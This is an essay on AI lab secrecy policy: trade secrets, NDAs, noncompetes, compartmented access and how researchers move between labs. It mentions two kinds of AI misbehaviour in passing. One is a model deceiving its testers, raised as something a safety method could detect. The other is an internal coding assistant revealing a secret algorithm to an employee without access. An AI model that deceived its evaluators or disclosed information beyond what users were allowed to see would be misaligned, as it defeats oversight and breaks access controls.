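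Ruth's lab may also be the wrong party to decide who gets its knowledge. It could sue her for repeating a recipe and publish the same recipe a month later. It could also license its weights to a careless company while her NDA keeps her from telling anyone. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls trade secret law "a poor way to protect the public interest". Companies often claim secrecy for information that may not qualify, and outsiders cannot check the claim without seeing the information.

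Owners do change their minds about what to publish. OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training recipe and data in detail in 2020, and Google published detailed work in 2022 on how a model's abilities grow with computing power and data. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* cites both examples and urges labs to return to that openness so that outside experts can study trends and risks. Even companies that call their models open usually release some information and keep the more valuable parts secret, as Villasenor (2025) told Congress in *Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race*.

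One reply is that a lab's commercial interest usually matches the public's. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has good reason to keep its weights from criminals and rivals. But that reason disappears when publishing becomes the better business strategy.

Only a public rule could bind the owner, and in the United States the Constitution limits what such a rule may cover. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) argues that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. It describes government classification of AI research as a classic prior restraint, an order forbidding speech in advance, which American courts rarely allow. A law against releasing dangerous weights would therefore be more likely to survive a court challenge than one against publishing training methods.

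A private promise of secrecy faces a smaller constitutional obstacle. In Cohen v. Cowles Media (1991), the Supreme Court held that a newspaper could be liable for breaking a promise to keep a source's name confidential. Ruth's lab can therefore hold her to a promise not to disclose its methods, even where the government might be unable to silence her. This remains the best argument for keeping private tools.

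Secrecy claims also need an outside check. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from the safety documents they must publish. An article on Lawfare proposes that the public's interest in knowing about catastrophic risks should sometimes outweigh the developer's economic interest, and that the government should be able to contest removals through a set procedure. Such a procedure would do little to spread dangerous know-how, since officials could examine disputed passages privately before publication.

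### Safety methods and people who want to leave

Rules that keep Ruth's recipe from spreading also keep her safety knowledge from spreading. If she has found an inexpensive way to detect that a model is deceiving its testers, other labs would benefit from hiring her at once. A noncompete also makes it harder for her to leave a lab she distrusts and found a more careful competitor, as Anthropic's founders tried to do, even though that is one of the strongest responses available to her.

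Staff moves can also harm safety. Axios notes that research programmes depend on trust and on teams that stay together for a long time, and that departures can interrupt projects. A safety team that loses a member every few months may never finish a difficult test.

Labs can also share safety methods without losing staff, by publishing the methods or lending staff to a government institute. This works well for a method that fits in a paper, but less well for the practical skill of testing a model, which people learn by working together. Publication also doesn't help someone who wants to leave. Under a noncompete, Ruth could still join a university or a charity, but few of these have the computing power to build a safer frontier model.

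### Narrower restrictions

Several proposals would restrict fewer people or less information, but none has a track record at the frontier labs. Barnett and Scher's list of about 400 open research questions includes how developers can secure algorithmic secrets and how governments can encourage them to do so.

The first design limits close scrutiny to people with sensitive access. Toner asked the Senate for "a scalpel", meaning a way to identify individuals who should not see highly sensitive secrets and to monitor those who do, and warned against broad measures aimed at immigrants. Just Security's tiered vetting follows the same idea. This approach suits model weights because a lab can log who accesses them. But a former custodian of the weights still remembers how the lab protects them. The lab can reduce that risk by changing its keys and procedures when the person leaves, which costs less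 than keeping them out of work for a year.

For recipes, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing secrets into compartments, each with its own NDA and list of authorised people. Ruth's agreement might then name three methods instead of everything she learned at the lab, which would make it easier to obey. They reserve these compartments for the third of their five levels. At the second, they already recommend sharing research only with those who need it, and using an exit procedure that ends access, recovers devices and reminds people of their duties.

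AI tools could defeat the compartments, because an internal coding assistant that can read the whole code base may reveal a method to someone who has no right to see it. Villasenor describes an employee who asks an AI system to write out an algorithm that no human at the company understands, then leaves to use it at a competitor. Villasenor thinks the company could still sue. The company would be better off if the assistant had been limited to what the employee was allowed to see.

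The fourth level includes a measure that might help with proof. A lab can give different people slightly different versions of a recipe, so that a version found elsewhere points to its source. xAI had no comparable evidence that OpenAI had used its secrets. Unlike a watermark on a document, an altered setting could survive being repeated aloud. But the lab would have to keep its own staff from relying on the wrong values, and it could trace a leak only if it saw the leaked version.

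Experts who advised on the study broadly agreed on the first two levels but disagreed about whether the benefits of the strictest ones outweigh the drawbacks. The fifth level could involve on-site living quarters and bans on travel and remote work. A lab that imposed such conditions on everyone would probably drive away many of the people it wanted to keep.

Another proposal is paid leave, in which a lab would pay Ruth to stay away from its rivals until her knowledge is out of date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a larger-scale precedent for controlling researchers by paying them well, Project Overcast, the American programme that brought German rocket scientists to the United States after the Second World War.

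California law makes this harder. In Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley (1965), the state's Supreme Court refused to let an employer end a retired employee's pension because he had joined a competitor, so a court might also refuse to let the lab stop paying Ruth if she joins a rival. The lab also cannot easily pay her in advance and demand the money back, because since January 1, 2026 a new statute has banned most "stay-or-pay" terms, which make workers repay money if they leave (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). The lab's safest course is to keep Ruth on the payroll with her agreement, since employees may not normally work for a competitor on the side. She could still quit on any day, and her salary may not be enough to keep her if a rival offers far more in shares.

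Labs would run an antitrust risk if they agreed to wait before hiring one another's weight custodians. In 2010 the Justice Department made Apple, Google and four other technology companies end agreements not to approach one another's employees. Toner wants the department to clarify that AI companies may cooperate against distillation and other security threats, but a hiring agreement would look much more like those earlier agreements. A law requiring a short waiting period with paid leave would be safer than a private arrangement.

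Exempting safety work from these restrictions would answer much of the objection about mobility, but it is hard to say what counts as safety work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, grew partly out of safety research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use it as their example of a valuable secret, because anyone who stole it before publication could have made every language model they trained better behaved and much more useful. An exemption for "safety researchers" would have let its inventors take it anywhere. An exemption for named methods, or for moves to a government institute or university, would be easier to apply.

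Official reports are much easier to exempt, because they seldom need to contain dangerous technical instructions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count protected reporting as a security measure from their second level up, since coworkers may be the first to notice an insider abusing access.
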